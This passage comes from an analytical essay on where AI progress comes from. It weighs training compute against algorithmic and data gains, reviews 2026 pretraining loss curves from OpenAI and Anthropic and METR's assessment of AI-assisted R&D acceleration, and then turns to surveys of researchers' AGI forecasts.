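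ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 log₁₀ C + period + developer + remainder.

Here y is the score corrected for guessing, so y / (1 − y) is the odds of a correct answer. The period term captures improvements that all developers share, and the developer term captures a company's lasting advantage. The remainder is specific to each model.

According to the equation, ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by e^0.79 ≈ 2.2. A model that scores 30 per cent has odds of 0.43. With ten times the compute, its odds become 0.94 and its score about 49 per cent. The same increase would take a model from 90 to 95 per cent, so extra compute seems to raise scores less near the top of the scale, even though its effect on the odds is constant.

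The other terms convert into compute in the same way. Shared progress added 0.69 to the log-odds between the first period and the last, and 10^(0.69/0.79) ≈ 7.5, so a developer in the first period would have needed 7.5 times the compute to do as well as one in the last. DeepSeek used its compute 2.3 times as efficiently as a group of small developers, and Microsoft about 61 times as efficiently. Within a single company, after allowing for the date, a model near the top of the range was 41 times as efficient as one near the bottom.

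Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute accounts for 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier. They reached this figure by breaking down the scores of just two of the 809 models in their dataset: the best from the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B (77 per cent from compute), and the best from the last, GPT-4.5 (88 per cent). Training compute rose about 5,000-fold between the two, compared with a 7.5-fold gain from shared methods. Across all 809 models, compute explains 32 per cent of the variation in scores, while 47 per cent is specific to individual models.

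The frontier figure also depends on uncertain estimates of compute. OpenAI has not published how much compute GPT-4.5 used, and the study uses an outside website's estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is eight times the largest run in Epoch AI's records. If GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4, or roughly 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, then compute rose about 260-fold from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5. At a gain of 0.79 in log-odds per tenfold increase in compute, that rise would explain about three quarters of the improvement, while the study's estimate would more than explain all of it.

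Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the website's figures, which made DeepSeek-V3 the best model in the last period, and compute remained the largest factor. But their figure for DeepSeek-V3's training compute, about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, matches a count of all 671 billion of its parameters, and the model uses only 37 billion for each token. Counting only those 37 billion gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times as much as Llama 2. Compute would then explain about a quarter of the improvement. This is not a proper re-estimate, because correcting every mixture-of-experts model in the data would also change the 0.79. But it shows that the 80 to 90 per cent estimate depends on a few numbers that could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

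### Methods in small models

The same study found that methods matter much more for small models. In early 2023 Google's Flan-UL2, trained with 10^23.1 FLOP, became the first model from a major developer to pass 15 per cent on MMLU-Pro. Nvidia's Minitron 4B later did slightly better with 10^21.4 FLOP, about a fiftieth as much. Shared progress and Nvidia's own advantage contributed about equally to this reduction. If the comparison includes small developers, the required compute fell by a factor of nearly 8,000.

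This is compatible with compute dominating at the frontier, because the two comparisons track different models. Over time, the best models have used better methods and thousands of times more compute, so most of their progress is credited to compute, the larger factor. The smallest model that reaches a given score has used less and less compute, so compute cannot explain why the score has held up. Developers can use the same improvement in methods to build a stronger model or a cheaper one.

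Part of the gain in small models comes from compute that these counts leave out. In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a large one. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the abilities of an earlier language model, BERT, using 3 per cent of its training compute, but BERT had to be trained first. Nvidia made Minitron in a similar way, by removing parts of a larger model and training what was left to imitate the original. That last step would take about 10^21.4 FLOP. Someone starting from nothing could not have built Minitron with so little compute.

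Whether cheap models eventually catch up with the frontier depends on the measure used. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves that on any measure with a ceiling, such as a percentage score, the gap between the frontier and a developer with a fixed budget must eventually close, provided that chips and methods keep improving for both. On a measure without a ceiling, such as the length of task a model can complete, the gap can last forever. The developer with the most compute may therefore soon have no advantage for a user who needs 95 per cent accuracy on a fixed task, but it will still have one for a user who wants ever longer tasks done.

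### A longer yardstick

Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before models score near 100 per cent, which makes it difficult to compare models over longer periods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. It assumes that a model's score depends on the difference between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, so two models can be compared even if they never took the same test.

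To separate the effect of compute from that of methods, the researchers compared models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama (1, 2 and 3.1). Models in the same generation share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. This partly avoids the selection problem that Whitfill raised. On average, capability rose by 0.168 for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. After subtracting this effect, the researchers found that better methods raised the capability of the best models by 0.297 a year. The compute-equivalent gain is e^(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold a year.

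The capability of the best models was rising by about 0.55 a year. If methods contributed about 0.3 of that, compute contributed a little less than half. This is the lowest share that any of these studies implies, and it is very uncertain. The Llama 2 models alone give a fourfold gain a year and the Llama 3.1 models twentyfold, and the full range is from no gain to fiftyfold. The calculation also assumes that methods help equally at every scale, which Gundlach's experiments contradict.

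A simple comparison supports a fairly high rate. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did much better on MMLU. This implies a gain of two- to fivefold a year, according to the essay for Epoch AI. The essay's overall best guess, including post-training, is tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent range of two- to fiftyfold. If training compute grows fivefold a year, compute would account for 41 per cent of the progress with a tenfold gain, 70 per cent with a twofold gain and 29 per cent with a fiftyfold gain.

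### What the studies leave out

Most of these studies count better data as algorithmic progress. Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that better data accounts for most of that progress.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models on combinations of training recipes and text collections, using one public example of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text improved the models as much as a 12-fold increase in compute, while the same switch in recipes was equivalent to a 3.7-fold increase. The 2019 text was about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The 2025 collection draws on a much larger part of the web, and its makers trained a classifier to select the pages that improve a model most.

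Making both changes together gave about a 15-fold gain, well short of the 44-fold gain expected from multiplying the separate gains of 12 and 3.7, although Patel and Han describe the two as mostly independent. As with Gundlach's components, combining separately measured improvements overstates the total. The balance may also be different in large models. Careful data selection helps a small model a lot because its capacity is limited, whereas a large model can learn from almost everything. Many improvements in model design were also valuable because they kept very large training runs from breaking down, a benefit that tests on small models cannot measure.

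Post-training is also largely missing from these estimates. Ho and colleagues excluded it from their 2024 estimate, and no one can fit a trend because developers publish too little about how much compute it uses. The essay for Epoch AI cites an estimate that the first reasoning models improved results on some science and mathematics tests by as much as a roughly tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have. Anthropic has informally put gains from post-training at threefold a year, without explaining how it got the number.

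Reasoning models create a further problem because they also use more inference compute. Mertens and colleagues left out ten of them because the data did not include their inference compute. When the researchers added these models back, compute's share at the frontier fell but was still the largest. The study of 38 benchmarks includes reasoning models but counts only training compute, so it attributes any gain from longer reasoning to better algorithms, even when the gain comes from more inference compute.

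The studies also leave out the compute that laboratories use for experiments and other research. Cunningham and colleagues looked for data on how much laboratories spend on running AI models for their own research and found none. They cite a statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026.

Finally, the evidence is getting old. The 2024 estimate and Gundlach's reconstruction cover data only through 2023, and Mertens's data end in March 2025. Cunningham and colleagues warn that estimates of training compute have been uncertain since 2024, because companies have published less. None of these studies covers 2026, when OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster.

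## 2026: faster progress and the positions researchers now hold

In 2026 OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall several times faster than before, and Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast as they had a year earlier. Outside evaluators are confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change at Anthropic. It may have contributed at OpenAI, but the company's figures do not show how much.

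### OpenAI's loss record

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the loss, which he calls log-perplexity, of the company's pretrained models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measures it on its own code that it holds back from training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began solving open mathematics problems. GPT-3.5's average uncertainty about the next token was therefore equivalent to a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and the later model's to a choice among 2.1.

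Pachocki argues that general ability comes mostly from better prediction. In his account, a developer builds a large computer and pretrains a model on a huge body of text. Prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then draw out the model's latent abilities. He links levels of loss, a measure of prediction error, to the abilities that emerged at each. At 0.99, a model could hold a fluent conversation. At 0.91, it could make good use of written-out reasoning, which led OpenAI to build its reasoning models. The advances in cybersecurity and mathematics came below 0.8. He expects more "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70, but says he does not know what they will be.

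In 2020 the main evidence that a lower loss brings new abilities was GPT-3, and Pachocki can now point to several more cases. He identified each one in hindsight, though, and he admits that nobody could have predicted which ability would appear at which loss. OpenAI was also improving its reinforcement learning over these years. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, objects that the loss and the models' mathematical ability could have improved together without one causing the other.

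Pachocki concedes four weaknesses in loss as a measure of progress. Companies use different training and test data, so their figures are hard to compare. A lower loss does not correspond to success at any task people care about. Loss also does not capture improvements outside pretraining, including long reasoning, which makes a model far more capable without lowering its loss. And nobody knows the lowest achievable loss.

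He expects that as models approach the floor, the loss will fall more slowly but each small reduction will bring a larger gain in intelligence. He may be right, but this makes his view harder to test, because he could count either a fast or a slow fall in the loss as rapid progress.

### Whether compute could explain the faster fall

Two days later METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, analysed the figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the record, which covers 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Going from 0.90 to 0.76 would have taken more than six years at the old rate, but takes about 11 months at the new one.

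Standard scaling laws suggest that the fall in loss should have slowed. If compute grows by the same factor every year and methods stay the same, the gap between the loss and its floor shrinks by the same fraction every year, so each year's fall is smaller than the last. To make the loss fall seven times as fast through compute alone, a developer would have to raise annual compute growth from fivefold to about 5⁷, or 78,000-fold, which is faster than anyone can add chips.

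This argument depends on steady growth in OpenAI's pretraining compute, which probably did not happen. Some of the fall in 2026 could come from larger runs that OpenAI had put off until better chips arrived.

The Chinese technology site 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives more exact figures from the chart, including 0.904 for GPT-4o and 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model. We can use the corrected Chinchilla formula, in which the gap above the floor shrinks as C^−0.178, to estimate how much more compute this improvement would need if methods had not changed. The result depends almost entirely on the floor:

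| Assumed floor | Gap for GPT-4o | Gap for GPT-6.2 Astra | Increase in compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.904 | 0.761 | 2.6-fold |
| 0.5 | 0.404 | 0.261 | 12-fold |
| 0.7 | 0.204 | 0.061 | 880-fold |

OpenAI could plausibly have increased its pretraining compute twelvefold between these models, but not 880-fold. The exponent also comes from web text and may differ for code. So the loss record shows steady scaling with fixed methods cannot have produced the break, but does not rule out a large contribution from a sudden increase in compute. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. That chart would help separate the two explanations.

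In a footnote, Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, but does not say how much each contributed. He says automation played a smaller part, although AI made "meaningful design contributions" to the most recent models.

### Possible faults in the measurement

Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph may be an artefact of how the company measured it. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely but possible, and notes that the held-out dataset is small.

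A change of tokeniser, the software that splits text into tokens, could have caused part of the break. OpenAI introduced a new one with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for it. A tokeniser that splits the same code into fewer, longer tokens makes each token harder to predict, so the average loss per token rises even if the model is no worse. If the new tokeniser produced 5 per cent fewer tokens, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be equivalent to 0.86 on the old scale, and most of its improvement over GPT-4 would not show on the chart.

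An error like this would make progress before 2025 look too slow and so exaggerate the break. It would not explain why the loss fell so steeply in 2026, unless OpenAI changed its tokeniser again. Microsoft has tested its own model, MAI-2 Base, on OpenAI's data with the same tokeniser, and it scored 0.819, close to the pretrained model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggested that companies with different tokenisers report the loss per byte of text instead.

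The choice of test data may matter more. OpenAI's record covers only code, and a developer can improve a model's predictions of code by adding code to its training data, without improving its predictions of other text as much. Pachocki leaves GPT-2 and GPT-3 off the chart because their predictions of code are a poor guide to their general ability.

### Anthropic's loss and its training compute

On 4 December Anthropic published its own curve, with an article by Jared Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, was the first author of OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling laws.

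Anthropic uses different data and units, so only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable. Its loss fell by about 0.018 a year between March 2023 and February 2025, from 0.313 for Claude 1 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Between April and November 2026 it fell 2.4 times as fast, by 0.043 a year, from 0.250 for Mythos Preview to 0.225 for an unreleased model. The best released model, Fable 5.2, has a loss of 0.237, which accounts for about half of that second drop. These rates are crude because each is based on two points, but Anthropic's curve shows nothing close to a sevenfold speedup. OpenAI's sudden change may therefore owe a good deal to circumstances at OpenAI, such as the timing of its larger runs.

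Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and often much less. Grok 4, from July 2025, had used about five times that amount. A company can evidently have one of the best models without one of the largest training runs. McCandlish's statement also makes outside estimates of compute look less reliable. One estimate put Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, at 8 to 15 times GPT-4's pretraining compute, which would be roughly 1.6 to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

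According to 机器之心, Kaplan, whose best-known work relates loss to training compute, says that better algorithms have become the main source of growth in models' abilities. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without slowing its research or ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run. But he also says that compute is perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it.

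If he is right, studies that count only the compute of final training runs are measuring a part of the total that matters less each year. The final runs of released models already accounted for only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending in 2024.

### What the loss leaves out

Kaplan's main objection to using loss as a measure of ability is that it cannot register the effects of reinforcement learning. He compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale:

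| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. GPT-4.5, a larger model without the reasoning training, had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points less. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

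Mowshowitz similarly concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models, with GPT-4.5 as the exception. GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, which came out nearly three years earlier. The tokeniser problem might hide real progress in pretraining, which could weaken his conclusion somewhat, but it doesn't affect the rise from GPT-4o to o3.

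This reading counts against the view that larger pretraining runs were the main source of progress in those years. Compute may still have contributed a lot, since OpenAI was using much more of it for reinforcement learning and reasoning.

In 2026 the earlier mismatch between loss and ability reversed. METR found no comparable acceleration in the capabilities index after OpenAI's loss began to fall seven times as fast, according to 机器之心. The faster fall in loss therefore does not mean that the models became useful seven times as fast.

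### When progress accelerated

Researchers disagree about whether progress accelerated again in 2026 or Anthropic was catching up with an earlier acceleration. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The length of tasks that models can complete, as measured by METR, began growing 40 per cent faster in October 2024. Both changes came around the time reasoning models appeared.

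In April 2026 Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures and found it in three. The fourth used WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. A single straight line fitted its results best. Epoch AI suggests that reinforcement learning had not focused on such restricted conditions. It also warns against crediting reasoning alone for the acceleration in the other three, because developers began using more inference compute and heavier reinforcement learning within the same few months.

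METR staff then worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to internal benchmark scores and compute data, and held about 15 interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a central estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

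METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI's help with research accounts for most of it, perhaps 80 per cent, though other causes probably mattered a lot in late 2025. If the pace has doubled, that guess means about 40 per cent of current progress depends on AI's help.

METR had thought a large acceleration unlikely, because returns to research diminish and progress depends on scaling compute. Others were surprised too. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

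Outsiders cannot fully check the result because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish said the redactions were necessary to avoid "handing out a road map for others to go faster", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

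The public figures also depend on how METR analysed them. Other reasonable choices give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gives 1.4. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may differ from the rest because it got the benefit of reasoning training a year later. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and Anthropic's went through a similar change in late 2025. If AI assistance were now doubling the industry's pace on top of that, the frontier should be moving four times as fast as before 2024, which it is not.

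This is a serious alternative to METR's account, and it fits METR's remark that other causes played a large part in late 2025. It probably does not explain everything. Reinforcement learning happens after pretraining, so its late arrival would not have made Anthropic's pretraining loss fall faster in 2026. But about half of that fall appears only in unreleased models, and the acceleration is much smaller than OpenAI's.

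### Research by AI, and what it does to the question

Until recently, people came up with the ideas and used compute to test them. AI systems that do research run on chips, so a company with more chips can now have more researchers. This makes it harder to treat compute and ideas as rival explanations for progress, because compute increasingly helps produce the ideas as well as test them.

Compute's measured share of progress is 41 per cent if training compute grows fivefold a year and methods add a tenfold gain, which is Epoch AI's best guess. If AI systems working as researchers doubled the pace at which methods improve, the gain from methods would become a hundredfold a year and compute's share would fall to 26 per cent, with the same growth in training compute. Yet the company would depend on compute more than before, because its researchers as well as its experiments would need chips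 to run.

The model by Whitfill and colleagues assumes that compute for experiments limits the search for better methods. If researchers' time were the real limit, a large supply of AI labour should speed up progress enormously. Anthropic employees who used its best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR estimates the company's overall speed-up at only about two times.

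One explanation is that the employees overestimate the benefit. METR (2026) had earlier urged caution about such claims, noting that the lines of code a company produces are hard to convert into research progress. Another is that experiments and the compute they use limit how fast researchers can make progress. If progress is proportional to labour raised to some power, a 12-fold increase in labour that only doubles progress implies a power of ln 2 / ln 12 ≈ 0.28. Another doubling would then need 12 times as much labour again, unless compute for experiments also grew. METR did not see evidence of significant bottlenecks in compute for experiments, or in anything else, over the next 12 months. However, it changed its mind several times as it received more information and has little confidence in this finding.

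Earlier in the year, METR had tried to measure AI's research ability more directly. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024 they had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, through 82 improvements. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that people needed roughly 16 hours, costing about $2,500, to cut the time by each further 1 per cent. METR let six AI models spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no improvement that survived checking, while GPT-5.5 improved the time by about 1 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5 per cent.

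These are small gains on a problem that people had already worked on extensively, and several stronger models have appeared since. Still, the test shows that models went from contributing nothing to contributing something useful within about a year. The contest's maintainer judged that about 70 per cent of the models' ideas could go into the project, though many were not very original.

Pachocki expects much more. He compares pretraining research with mathematics, where OpenAI's models went suddenly from little success to a stream of important results, and says that an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. He acknowledges that a mathematician can check a proof by thinking, while an AI researcher usually has to train a model to find out whether an idea works. But he argues that researchers in the field have often missed simple insights for years.

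Data research may be easier to automate. Patel and Han found that better data had improved small models more than better designs had. They cite Greenblatt's observation that AI researchers could make many improvements to data by trial and error, training models on different selections of text and comparing the results. Each trial can be fairly cheap. But selections that help small models may not help large ones, so they still need a costly test on a large model.

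### Naam's evidence from real work

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks popular measures greatly overstate what AI can do and how fast it is improving. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he focuses on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a person. Forecasters have extended the trend in time horizons to predict that AI will do years of human work on its own by 2027.

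Benchmarks need tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, so their designers tend to pick tidy problems. Naam compared the trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google, where people give AI messier tasks at work. The models could only complete much shorter tasks there. OpenAI's internal time horizon at an 80 per cent success rate also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted, so the gap between benchmarks and work was widening. On this evidence, a given gain on benchmarks improves useful work less and less.

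Four months is a short period for measuring a trend, and employees may give a better model harder tasks, which would hold down its success rate. Naam also had little data from Anthropic, which has published less than OpenAI. METR mentions evidence that Anthropic's index has sometimes understated the growth of real-world effects.

Still, Naam's findings are compatible with most of the evidence for acceleration. METR's estimate is explicitly about well-specified tasks, and METR lists the index's focus on checkable problems among the reasons the estimate might be too high. WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, so it would be natural for progress to speed up there first. Naam and the more optimistic forecasters disagree mainly about whether progress will also speed up in the rest of human work.

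### Where the researchers stand

Amodei still holds his broad scaling hypothesis. Kaplan's figures do not contradict it, because it was never about compute alone. Amodei's recent decisions suggest that he also takes AI-led research seriously. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. According to Faisal, he has also proposed that laboratories wait a set number of days before using a new frontier model for AI research. That wait would accomplish little if progress came only from larger computers.

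Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has quickly brought his AGI forecast forward. In December 2025 he expected AGI in 5 to 10 years, or between late 2030 and 2035. In May 2026 he said about 2030, and in October 2026 he said 2028 or 2029. In ten months, the early end of his forecast moved about two years earlier and the late end about six.

His definition, which Marcus endorsed, is among the strictest because it covers everything the human mind can do. The abilities he has named as missing include continual learning, long-term planning and consistency, meaning that a system should not excel at hard problems and then fail at easy ones. He wants to push scaling as far as it will go because he thinks it will be at least a key part of AGI and might be all of it, but he suspects that one or two further breakthroughs will be needed. His early date therefore depends partly on discoveries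 not yet made, though AI researchers could make them come sooner.

Hassabis and Pachocki disagree more about what larger models will lack than about how valuable they are. Hassabis also expects AGI far sooner than Ng, who still says it is decades away, and he has more confidence in language models as a foundation than LeCun or Marcus do.

Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) asks a panel of researchers to assess the field about every five years. In the November 2026 report, the panel says that scaling is reaching its limits. There is good evidence for this if it means ever larger training runs with the same methods. Human text is finite, runs are approaching the length at which developers would do better to wait for improved chips, and Anthropic has stayed at the frontier without very large runs. But pretraining is still improving. OpenAI's loss fell faster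 in 2026 than in any earlier year on the company's chart.

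## What surveys of researchers predicted, 2016 to 2026

Famous researchers' forecasts differ as widely as Hassabis's and Ng's, but surveys give some idea of which views are common in the wider field. In December 2024, researchers who had published at leading AI venues estimated a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2042. Most respondents to another survey, published in March 2025, doubted that scaling would be enough to reach AGI.

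The dates are less reliable than they look, because they vary with the question asked. Another group in the 2024 survey answered a question about jobs instead of tasks, and its date was 2098.

### Ford's interviews

Between February and August 2018, Martin Ford interviewed 23 prominent people in AI, including Ng, Hinton, Bengio, LeCun, Hassabis, Marcus and Brooks. He asked each of them for a year by which there would be at least a 50% chance that human-level AI existed. Eighteen gave a year, most of them anonymously, and five declined (Ford 2018, *Architects of Intelligence*).

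The average of the 18 guesses was 2099, 81 years from 2018. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist working at Google, gave the earliest year, 2029, and Brooks gave the latest, 2200. Four of the guesses were for 2040 or earlier, and the other 14 were for 2068 or later. Perhaps the early group thought the main ideas already existed and the later group thought new ones were needed, but we can't check because most of the guesses are anonymous. Thirteen of the 18 were a whole number of decades from 2018, such as 50, 80 or 100 years, so they were probably rough impressions rather than calculations.

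Many of the interviewees told Ford that an unknown number of hurdles remained on the way to AGI. More than half of them were what he calls agnostics or critics of deep learning. He expected this group to say that deep learning was only "one tool in the toolbox" and that further progress would need ideas from other parts of AI. On that view, larger computers alone would not be enough.

Ford noted that 2099 was late compared with other surveys, most of which gave dates between 2040 and 2050. Müller and Bostrom conducted one of these in 2012 and 2013 and reported it in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016). They surveyed people who had attended a conference on the philosophy of AI or either of two AGI conferences, members of a Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited authors in the field. Their results probably skewed early, because people who go to AGI conferences tend to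 believe in the goal, and respondents were asked only about a machine that could do most human professions as well as a typical person.

### Four surveys of published researchers

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has led a larger series called the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). She and her colleagues email everyone they can reach who recently published at certain leading venues, famous or not. The 2016 and 2022 surveys covered two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and the next two added four more venues. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the questions have stayed nearly identical, so the results can be compared over time.

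Some respondents estimate when "high-level machine intelligence" will arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimate when "full automation of labor" will arrive, meaning that machines could carry out the work of every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both groups consider what will be feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, and ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

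The last two columns show the year in which the combined forecast reaches 50 per cent.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | All tasks | All jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

AI Impacts did not publish the 2024 survey until September 2026, when its answers were more than 18 months old. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the researchers sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, then removed people they had invited by mistake.

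In eight years the all-tasks date moved 19 years earlier, and the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18. The date moved most between 2022 and October 2023, a fourteen-month period that AI Impacts calls eventful. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 in that time. The wider choice of venues could also explain some of the change.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a pattern that some people see in older forecasts, a "moving horizon" in which forecasters place AGI 15 to 25 years away whenever someone asks, though the evidence comes from a small dataset. The ESPAI results do not follow this pattern. If respondents had kept saying 45 years, their 2024 forecast would have been 2069. But their latest answer, 18 years, is within the 15-to-25-year range, so the pattern could still appear. If researchers surveyed in 2027 also say 18 years, their forecast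 will have moved to 2045.

### How the dates are calculated

In each survey, respondents give three pairs of a year and a probability. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's answers, averages the curves, and takes the year in which the average reaches 50 per cent as the headline date. This date is therefore not a typical respondent's answer. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement, and shows how the headline dates depend on these choices.

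An averaged date can be unstable. Suppose 51 of 100 respondents are certain that AGI will arrive by 2040 and the other 49 are certain that it won't arrive before 2100. The averaged curve passes 50 per cent by 2040, but if two people switch from the first group to the second, it doesn't pass 50 per cent until at least 2100. Real answers are spread more evenly, but the combined date can still move by decades even if most respondents change their forecasts by much less.

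The format of the question also affects the forecasts. Respondents asked for the year by which an event will have a given probability tend to give earlier forecasts than those asked for the probability that it will happen within a given number of years.

### All tasks and all jobs

In 2022, ESPAI's date for when all jobs would be automatable was 105 years later than its date for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2024, it was 56 years later. The date for jobs should be no later than the date for tasks, because machines that can do every task can do those that make up any job. It could be earlier, since people do many things that no job requires.

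AI Impacts randomly assigns each person one of the two questions, so individual respondents did not necessarily contradict themselves. In 2023, 774 people answered the question about jobs, according to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. But random assignment should give the two groups roughly the same views on average, so a gap this large must come from the questions.

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues say in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that they do not know what causes the gap between the answers about tasks and jobs, but they point to some differences between the questions. People asked about jobs first estimate when machines could do particular occupations, such as surgeon or AI researcher, and these examples may remind them of difficulties that the abstract phrase "every task" does not. Only people asked about tasks are told to assume that science will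 continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also be picturing employers actually replacing everyone, despite the instruction to consider only what is feasible.

Adamczewski proposes combining the answers to both questions and showing how widely they vary. This gives a better picture of the uncertainty, but it can't show which question better captures what researchers believe.

Changes between surveys are more informative than the dates, because the questions are worded the same way each time. From 2022 to 2024, the all-tasks date moved 17 years earlier and the all-jobs date 66 years earlier. These shifts are good evidence that researchers came to expect faster progress, but much weaker evidence that they expect AGI in 2042.

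The gap also makes it hard to say whether famous researchers were more cautious than their colleagues. Ford's average of 2099 is 38 years later than the all-tasks date from 2016, but 39 years earlier than the all-jobs date.

### Who responds, and who never gets an invitation

Nine out of ten people invited to the 2024 survey did not reply. If those who expect AGI soon are more eager to answer questions about it, the predicted dates will be too early. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace argues that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the survey method is. She and her colleagues try to prevent this bias by paying respondents and revealing little about the questions in advance. In 2023 they also compared different groups and found that most responded at similar rates. But such comparisons can only use facts known about everyone invited, and nobody knows what the people who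 didn't reply think about AGI.

The survey may also miss many of the people who know the newest models best. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks researchers at the frontier companies are probably under-represented, because these companies now publish less at the venues it uses to find participants.

Staff at these companies may expect much faster progress than other people do. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, surveyed Anthropic's staff and American adults. Of the staff, 91 per cent expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of the public. Over half of the staff, but only 5 per cent of American workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by then.

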